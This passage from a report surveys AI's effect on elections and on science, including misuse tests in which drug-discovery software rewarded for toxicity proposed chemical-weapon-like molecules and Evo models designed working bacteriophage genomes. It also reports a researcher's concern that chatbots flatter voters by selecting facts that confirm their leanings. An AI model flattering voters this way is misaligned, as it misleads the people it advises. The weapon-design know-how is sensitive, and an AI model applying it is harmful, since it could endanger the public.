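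The evidence is strong enough to reject the prediction that deepfakes would obviously decide elections in 2024, but it does not show that they had no effect. A small change in turnout or in the vote could not be distinguished from the effects of the economy, the candidates and other campaign events.

Some of AI's harm to elections may also not show up in vote totals. NPR (2024) describes an Indonesian party that used AI to reanimate the dictator Suharto, who had died in 2008, so that he could endorse its candidates. Viewers who remembered his death would hardly have taken the video for a real recording. The same article quotes the view that AI caused "a general polluting of the information ecosystem", in which people began to give up. The legal scholar Nate Persily told Axios that the main danger is that dishonest politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, rather than that AI fakes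 will fool people. Such a loss of trust is plausible but even harder to measure than persuasion, because trust in news and politicians can fall for many other reasons.

### The exposure argument

Sceptics can accept every result from the persuasion experiments and still doubt that AI will have much influence on elections. The experiments measure how a conversation with an AI affects the people who have it, but AI's influence on an election also depends on how many people have such conversations.

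In 2023, misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that AI fakes would have little effect because demand, rather than supply, limits misinformation. False content was already abundant before generative AI, but most people saw little of it because a small group of users who sought it out consumed most of it.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. In an electorate of 10 million, a campaign's chatbot talks to 2 per cent of voters, or 200,000 people. It raises support for the candidate among them by 5 percentage points, which is 10,000 voters. Half of the effect lasts until election day, leaving 5,000. The average shift across the electorate is:

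5 points × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

If all 5,000 voters would otherwise have chosen the rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice as much, or 0.1 points. The table varies one number at a time.

| | Effect on people reached (points) | Voters reached | Effect that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting example** | 5 | 2% | 50% | 0.05 |
| **Weak effect** | 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.02 |
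| **Strong effect** | 16 | 2% | 50% | 0.16 |
| **Most of it fades** | 5 | 2% | 15% | 0.015 |
| **None of it fades** | 5 | 2% | 100% | 0.1 |
| **Very low reach** | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0025 |
| **Moderate reach** | 5 | 8% | 50% | 0.2 |
| **Very high reach** | 5 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 |

Most of these values have some basis in evidence. A pro-Harris chatbot shifted stated votes by about 2 points in 2024, and the most persuasive system in the UK study of political issues had an estimated effect of 16 points. In the longest follow-up, roughly 15 per cent of the initial effect remained.

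Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but reach matters most in practice because it can vary most. In the table, the strong effect is eight times the weak one, and an effect that never fades is about seven times one that mostly fades, but the highest reach is 500 times the lowest. Getting five times as many voters to talk to a chatbot would help a campaign more than making the chatbot twice as persuasive.

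A system that can hold 2,000 conversations a day could in principle reach 200,000 people in 100 days. The technology is therefore no longer the main limit on reach, which may now depend more on how willing people are to have these conversations.

A shift of 0.05 points would almost never decide an election, but it could have decided the 2000 presidential election. George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a gap of about 0.01 points. The 0.05-point example also leaves out factors that could make the effect larger or smaller. Each conversation would have more effect if a campaign reached only undecided voters in close races, but a chatbot that mostly attracted the campaign's own supporters would change few votes.

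### Voters who consult chatbots

The main weakness of the exposure argument is that it treats political persuasion as something people come across while doing something else. Many people now open a chatbot and ask it questions. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

Far fewer used chatbots for politics. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew finding that 8 per cent of adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is around 20 million people, and four times the 2 per cent in the example above. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports an earlier poll of 1,892 registered voters, in May, in which 15 per cent said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. The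 two surveys differed in their questions and in whom they covered, but some people probably also planned to use chatbots and never did. The May poll also suggests that many more voters were likely to encounter AI in the summaries above Google's search results, without choosing to use a chatbot.

Most of these people did not ask for a recommendation. Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined Grok conversations and donated ChatGPT conversations, and found that between 5 and 18 per cent of queries were political. Bode and Groome report that users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for. Neither set of conversations represents chatbot users in general. Grok, for example, is built into X, where people often argue about politics.

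NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he remarked that it had once refused to discuss politics, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but that it could compare candidates by criteria he chose. He then said that he usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Donald Trump's movement. When he asked about immigration, ChatGPT summarised the record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It added that her opponent had published less on the subject, and that it had not assumed the opponent held the usual Democratic positions.

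This is careful behaviour, and arguably better than a campaign leaflet would have given Johnson, but he still called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that support a voter's existing leaning, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much. If this is the usual effect, chatbots will harden opinions more than they change them. The overall vote might hardly move, even if many voters became less open to the other side.

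Factual errors are easier to measure. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Bode and Groome report that the answers were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but less often when the question was in Spanish. Some models refused to answer. If each of the 20 million people had asked one such question, an error rate of 5 to 8 per cent would have produced 1 million to 1.6 million wrong answers. Many of those people asked about other things, and some errors would have been harmless, but someone who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote.

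In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) found that chatbots also recommended candidates, which ChatGPT had declined to do for Johnson. Chatbots did better with conspiracy theories. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice asked six of them hypothetical questions about elections, and Bode and Groome call the chatbots' rejection of conspiracy theories promising. Election officials could help correct the remaining errors, but Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst who studies how these officials use AI, sees a sizeable communication gap between them and AI companies.

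Combining the 8 per cent of adults who consulted chatbots with the 5-point effect in the example would be a mistake, because the experimental effects came from models instructed to persuade, and ordinary chatbots have no such instructions. Nobody has measured how much an ordinary chatbot changes votes when a voter asks it for help.

Even a slight political lean could matter, however. If a chatbot used by 8 per cent of voters moved them by 1 point on average, and the whole effect lasted because they asked shortly before voting, the result would shift by 0.08 points, more than with the campaign chatbot in the starting example. A rival campaign can answer an advert, but it usually doesn't know what a chatbot has told a voter in private. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. Outsiders have trouble checking such assurances because, as Batista points out,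 AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose the sources behind an answer.

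## Case reports, trials and publication data on AI in science

General-purpose models have produced the best-known recent AI results in mathematics and theoretical physics, while specialised models still have the stronger record in biology and medicine. A society that gave up general-purpose models would therefore lose many of the mathematical proofs, but it would still have the protein structures predicted by specialised models.

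| Result | Kind of model | Main check so far |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures from AlphaFold | Specialised | Blind comparison with laboratory structures |
| Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring | Specialised | A trial with 71 patients |
| Counterexample to the invariant subspace problem | General-purpose | Proof-checking software and mathematicians |
| 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations | General-purpose | Experts' own answers |
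| Enzyme system resembling CRISPR | General-purpose | Function still unknown in October 2026 |

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold's accuracy is well established because its developers could not see the answers in advance. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and teams try to predict those shapes from the amino acid sequences. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a typical error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best team's typical error was nearly three times as large.

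Laboratories have checked only a small fraction of the 200 million protein structures that DeepMind published from AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which tends to be low where the protein has no fixed shape. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, doesn't count models like AlphaFold as AI scientists, because people still choose the question, the training data and the measure of success.

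More than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, but that figure does not measure what they have achieved with it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structures were already known before AlphaFold, for which the predictions added little, with proteins that had no structural information. After AlphaFold, basic research on the proteins without known structures rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the others. Early-stage drug development has not yet shifted towards them, though it may do so later. Laboratories kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using the predictions as an aid.

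This evidence is unusually good because it includes a comparison group, which most claims about AI and science lack. AlphaFold has changed which proteins biologists study, but any effect on treatments will take longer to appear.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced drugs that AI helped to design. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and that existing drugs can slow but not stop. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, the developer used its PandaOmics program to pick out an enzyme called TNIK as a target and its Chemistry42 program to design a small molecule to block it.

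An earlier trial compared three dosing schedules with a placebo over 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* adds that the trial had 71 patients at 22 sites in China, and that several had liver injuries that needed monitoring.

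The trial had 71 patients in four groups of about 18, so a few unusual patients could have shifted a group's average considerably. It was also designed mainly to test safety, not to prove that the drug works.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received a dose in September. The company plans to treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks, which should give a much clearer answer. Roughly two in five drugs that reach this stage have failed.

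The rentosertib trial compares the drug with a placebo, so even a clear success would be better evidence about the drug than about AI. To judge how Insilico's software compares with a team of ordinary chemists, researchers would need development times and success rates for many AI-designed drugs, including the ones that companies quietly dropped.

### Mathematical proofs

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, rules such as rotations and stretches that transform every vector in a space. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller space that the operator maps into itself. In a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers, every operator maps some line into itself. A bounded operator is one that cannot stretch a vector by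 more than some fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts how hard human mathematicians had found the invariant subspace problem. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without such subspaces in the more general Banach spaces, but this left the Hilbert case open. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, then withdrew their paper after a gap turned up within days.

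The answer is no, and Claude's paper proves it by constructing an operator with no such subspace:

1. Take an operator on a finite-dimensional space that is nilpotent, which means that applying it enough times sends every vector to zero.
2. Extend it to a larger space, linking copies of the same block with small perturbations, and keep repeating this in ever larger spaces.
3. Take the limit of these operators, which is a bounded operator on the infinite-dimensional space.
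4. Suppose that the limit has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, and derive a contradiction.

Claude built on a result that OpenAI published in October about hyperinvariant subspaces, which are invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Claude read a construction from that work on 5 November, and an internal research version of the model found the full proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the presentation.

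Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. But this check does not establish that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) addressed this by rebuilding the proof independently and tracing each definition back to Lean's standard library. The statement matched the Hilbert-space problem, and the proof passed three separate checkers. When the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, Lean rejected the proof.

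Other proofs came from publicly available models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a simple test shows a polynomial map to be reversible near every point, then the map is reversible as a whole. AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and some have solved open problems for people with no formal training in mathematics.

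We can't tell from these successes how often the models succeed. A company announces the problem its model solved, but seldom lists those the model worked on for weeks without solving. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because a proof can be checked in days, while testing a drug takes years. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most of the recent AI discoveries have been in areas where checking is relatively fast.

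### Physics calculations and physics research

Benchmarks avoid this selection problem because they report failures too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. One is to work out how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. Without AI, a typical problem would take a leading expert on it about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer.

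OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33. Without web search, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the models seem to have memorised much of the literature. Astra at first appeared to get several more wrong, but the experts rechecked these problems and found mistakes in their own solutions.

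Each agent attempted the set only once, so a gap of one or two problems means little. Chandra and colleagues also call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies a known method to a new case, and somebody had already decided what was worth calculating.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process. Forty-two physicists turned their own past projects into 56 tasks. An agent receives a brief like the one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, then has to read the literature, choose a method, carry out the work and write a paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicist considers essential. The agents had ten hours, while the original projects had taken about 270 days on average.

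| | Calculations passed (TheoPhysEval, with web search) | Research projects passed (FrontierPhysics) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 27% |

No model did better on the projects than Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 46 of its 168 attempts. The physicists who read through Astra's failed attempts found careless reasoning in 48 per cent of them and poor scientific judgement in 34 per cent. For example, an agent might check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. The physicists rarely blamed a lack of knowledge for the failures.

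The tests were somewhat harsh. You and colleagues found that nine of Astra's attempts had been wrongly marked as failures. The physicists also wrote the requirements with their own papers in mind, so it is not surprising that those papers scored 96 per cent when an AI reviewer graded them. But a few marking errors can't explain a drop from 98 to 23 per cent. Today's general-purpose models can do a physicist's calculations much more reliably than they can run a physicist's project. This may be why, as Chandra and colleagues note, agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they have made several in mathematics, where the open problems are often already stated.

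### The CRISPR-like finding

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the finding as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, so it was too early to call it a new editing tool.

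A dispute soon arose over who had found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already made "essentially the same finding". The team had not published the finding but had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the announcement suggested.

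Two groups can easily find the same thing independently if they search the same public databases, and this happened often before AI. Mestre's suspicion about human guidance matters more for judging Claude than who found it first. If a biologist told the agents which enzymes to look for and where, Claude did a very large search quickly, which is useful but much less than a "Claude-led" discovery. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing the instructions it gave the agents and when people stepped in.

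A proof would have been much easier to judge, because anyone can run a Lean file to check it. To judge a claim that AI made a discovery on its own, readers need to know who suggested what to whom, and only the company can see that history.

### What separation would cost

Aguirre's premise that narrow tools can supply almost everything people want from AI has so far fit the results in medicine much better than those in mathematics.

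The models that produced the mathematical and physical results belong to the same families as those that shifted people's opinions in experiments. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery* recommends GPT-6 Astra for mathematics and also offers researchers help with grant applications, which are meant to persuade funders. Nobody appears to have published a test of how persuasive Anthropic's internal research model is, but it would be surprising if it were less persuasive than the older Claude models that did well in such tests.

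Mathematics might not always need a general-purpose model. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which can't write a speech, reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems by searching for proofs in Lean. But DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate AlphaProof's training problems from ordinary language into Lean, so a government that wanted narrow mathematical AI would still have relied on a general model to build it. Tegmark's scheme for provably safe tools similarly relies on a powerful AI to write them.

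The line between specialised and general-purpose models is also becoming less clear in biology. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for the life sciences and offers it to qualified research organisations, but the model reasons about evidence and uses specialised tools much as a general-purpose model would. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory and a two-sentence prompt, and Claude analysed the chemical data in about twenty minutes. It estimated the sample's purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. Routine steps like this slow drug development, but Anthropic's announcement covers only two analyses, which the company chose itself, so it can't show how often Claude gets such work wrong.

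The preliminary report of a United Nations panel of 40 experts, released in July 2026, found that AI reasons at expert level in mathematics and science and is speeding up the development of drugs and vaccines. It also found that people already use AI to produce misinformation and could use it for fraud, cyberattacks and biological threats. The Jerusalem Post covered the report under the headline *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, but the panel warned of catastrophic harm in general, not harm to science. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said there is currently no scientific way to guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two reports are not entirely independent.

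### Publication data

Individual discoveries show little about how AI affects science as a whole. The largest attempt to measure this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in Nature in 2026. They trained a language model to recognise, from the title and abstract, papers that used AI as a research method. They applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and it identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 per cent, as AI papers.

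Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Successful scientists with large budgets may be more likely to take up AI, which could explain these differences. That explanation is less likely because an advantage remained among people whose early careers looked similar. Hao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

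The results were less encouraging for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues used another model to map the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how far a batch of papers spread out from its centre. Batches of AI papers spread out 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, so researchers who followed up the same AI work were often not building on each other's results. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

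The 4.63 per cent is a difference between AI papers and other papers, not a measured fall in the range of science since AI arrived. AI papers make up under 1 per cent of the total, so they can't yet have narrowed science very much. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, and the most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that have little in common with a chatbot. The early data on language models fit the same pattern but cover only a couple of years.

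Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold moved biologists towards proteins that few people had studied, which appears to contradict the previous finding. The two are compatible if data attracts researchers, because AlphaFold supplied structures where none had been available. AI may narrow a field when it only analyses existing data, but broaden it when it fills in missing data. Funders who worry about narrowing could therefore pay for more projects that produce data on neglected subjects.

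### Fabricated and low-quality papers

Many scientists now use language models to write their papers. The count by Hao and colleagues mostly misses this use because abstracts rarely mention it. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Most of this is presumably harmless editing, and it helps researchers who have to publish in a second language.

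Fabricated or worthless papers are much harder to count, but a few narrower counts exist. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported that it had checked 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About fifty of them, or roughly 1 per cent, cited works that did not exist. An invented reference is a sign of carelessness, but the research may still be sound, so this is not a rate of fabricated research. The rate of invented references may also be higher in science generally, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions.

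Researchers at the University of Surrey found a more worrying pattern in formulaic papers that used a large public survey of Americans' health to link a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single disease. Journals published about four of these a year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 between January and early October 2024. The researchers rechecked 28 of the findings, all on depression, and only 13 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of links people could have tested. They suspected that AI had helped produce the papers in bulk but couldn't show it for individual papers, and companies were selling ready-made papers long before ChatGPT.

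Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, warns against treating AI as simply a way to speed up science, and compares it with adding lanes to a motorway that leads to a tollbooth. Peer review is one such bottleneck. Requarth cites a study in the journal Science by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that scientists produced 24 to 89 per cent more papers after they began using language models, depending on their field and background. The number of people qualified to review those papers has not grown nearly as fast.

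Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing has become a misleading sign of quality. More complex prose went with better work in papers written without AI, but with worse work in papers written with it. A weak paper that reads well because of AI is a small case of AI persuasion, aimed at a busy reviewer.

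## Misuse tests of specialised scientific models

Specialised scientific models can't write propaganda, but some can design toxic molecules or the genomes of working viruses. The two best-known tests of these abilities stopped well short of producing a weapon. In one, the researchers made nothing physical, and in the other they made viruses that infect only bacteria. Both tests are still evidence against the idea that an AI system is safe because it is narrow and scientific.

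### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, to give a talk on how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the company's researchers as saying that the thought "had never previously struck us".

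The company's software proposed new molecules and scored them, with a penalty for predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues turned the penalty into a reward. In less than six hours, on a five-year-old Mac, the software produced 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the software predicted that a number of these would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this toxicity tool as an example of dual use.

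Urbina found the exercise unsettling because it felt like ordinary work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company had already used the same software to look for medicines that act on the protein that nerve agents attack, because such medicines can help people with Alzheimer's disease. The company could hardly have removed the dangerous knowledge from the software without giving up that work.

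However, the researchers had only a list of predictions. Software can be wrong about toxicity, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still have had to work out how to make it, get the materials, produce enough of it without being poisoned, and find a way to deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the software made weapons easier to develop.

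That evidence is hard to get ethically. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already gone too far by running the program, and decided not to narrow down the list, even by computer. They were probably right to stop, but as a result nobody knows how many of the 40,000 predictions were correct.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is stronger against costly rules than against the modest measures the researchers proposed. They wanted universities to teach science students about misuse, and companies to have a hotline for reporting anyone who designed toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. They also suggested that developers offer such models through an application programming interface (API), which lets people use a model without getting a copy of it. The developer can then limit what the model produces and see who is using it.

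### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from gaining a dangerous ability. The developers of ESM3, which designs proteins, and Evo 2, which analyses and generates DNA sequences, tried this by excluding data about certain viruses from training. Both models learn patterns from natural examples, much as a language model learns from text, so they should do badly on the kinds of virus that were excluded.

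EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. The company trained it on 2.78 billion natural proteins, after removing virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants.

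The exclusions had the intended effect. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that ESM3 became noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. On some tasks involving the excluded viruses, Evo 2 did no better than chance.

A model trained without viral data may score poorly on viral tasks for other reasons. Teran (2026) notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that large biological models generally struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. A better test compares the same model with and without the data. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors did this with Evo 2 and found that a version also trained on data from human viruses was better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

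The same comparison shows that excluding the data also hinders legitimate research. Vaccine developers want to know which variants will escape immunity so that they can update a vaccine in time, and the exclusion makes the open model less useful to them as well as to an attacker. The effect is limited to work on the excluded viruses, since Evo 2 can still help with human genetics, crops or bacteria.

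The exclusion may also be partly reversible once a model is public. In a commentary in Science, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the exclusion "commendable" but said it was unclear how easily and how far someone could undo it.

### AI-designed viruses

Inglesby and Hanke were commenting on the first complete virus genomes designed by generative AI, which Science published on 6 August 2026. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. They based their designs on ΦX174, a small phage that biologists have studied for decades.

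The models generated thousands of candidates, and the researchers chose nearly 300 of them. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of these, and that 16 (5.6 per cent) produced phages that reproduced and killed bacteria. Simon Jackson, a phage researcher at Waikato University, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, so natural evolution may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. Even so, three of the new phages outcompeted the original.

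The medical purpose was to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Resistant infections number more than 2.8 million a year in the United States and kill more than 35,000 people, according to Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists*. Doctors can sometimes use phages instead of antibiotics, but bacteria become resistant to phages too. Hie hopes to overcome this with a mixture of genetically different phages, because bacteria would be less able to resist them all at once. In the laboratory, a mixture of the new phages killed E. coli that had become resistant to ΦX174. Nobody has yet shown that AI-designed phages are safe or effective in patients.

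As precautions, the researchers used models that were not trained on viruses that infect people, and they worked with harmless laboratory bacteria. The New York Times (2026) reports that the new phages pose no threat to humans because they all resemble ΦX174, which can infect only bacteria. The researchers also advise anyone who designs whole genomes to consult safety specialists throughout the project.

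Biologists disagree about how original the designs were. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading told Science Media Centre that the models had generated hundreds of genomes unlike any found in nature. The blogger eukaryote (2026), who has some academic background in phages, is less impressed. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* compares the work to giving a language model many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross, and then announcing that the model writes poetry. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a genome can differ from every known sequence and still be a variation on a familiar one. A model that can vary a well-studied phage may be far from designing an unfamiliar virus. Though unimpressed, the blogger still wants the work to stop, and doubts that it will help medicine much.

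Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, thinks these models pose less risk than ordinary language models because somebody has to test each genome in a laboratory, and most fail. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that making long DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. These difficulties should stop most amateurs, but they would be less of an obstacle to a well-funded laboratory with trained staff.

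Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* is right that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, but the study does weaken the argument that whole genomes are too complicated for AI to design. Inglesby and Hanke want the law to require companies that make DNA to order to screen each order for dangerous sequences. Most countries leave this screening voluntary. According to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they also wrote that using AI to generate genomes of pathogens that infect people, animals or plants "should not be pursued".

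### Biosecurity levels for data

If training data largely determines what a biological model can do, governments could control the most dangerous data instead of the models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data into five biosecurity data levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
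| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect people, animals or plants | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening before any access |

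At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They send their programs to it instead of downloading the data, and only results that pass a safety check can leave. Researchers in England already analyse patients' health records this way.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for the United States. The scientist in charge of a project would classify the data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, but only for new data. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly saves lives in an epidemic.

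The proposal is attractive mainly because data on dangerous viruses is scarce. It takes money and expertise to measure in a laboratory what a virus does, so this data may be the closest thing in AI to the enriched uranium in Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with nuclear weapons. Controlling the data could also make it safer to publish the models. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern isn't about the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

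The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs such measurements to learn dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from genetic sequences alone, and cite an early version of the phage study as a reason to doubt the assumption. Large collections of sequences are already public, and the proposal would not restrict them. It would also achieve little if other countries with large biology programmes did not adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders easily.

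Small laboratories might find the system expensive, because trusted research environments need secure computers powerful enough to train AI, and some of the proposed safeguards depend on specialised hardware that few universities have. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees helping to keep it running. Without that money, the rules could leave research on dangerous viruses to a few rich institutions.

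### Managed access to models

Managed access means giving a model's riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. Carter and Butchello (2026) describe a version in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. They sort biological AI models into four risk levels and base the checks on both the risk level and the kind of access.

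| Risk level | Who can download the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

A level 1 model might predict whether two proteins will interact, while a level 4 model might have been trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and data from new experiments on how their variants behave.

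A doctoral student who wants to use a level 3 model through the API might only need a university email address. To download it, she might also have to show a passport or join a video call, and prove that she belongs to the scientific community, for example with a publication. The download requires more proof because nobody can supervise a copy on her own computer. Through the API, the developer can notice unusual requests and keep the model's safeguards in place.

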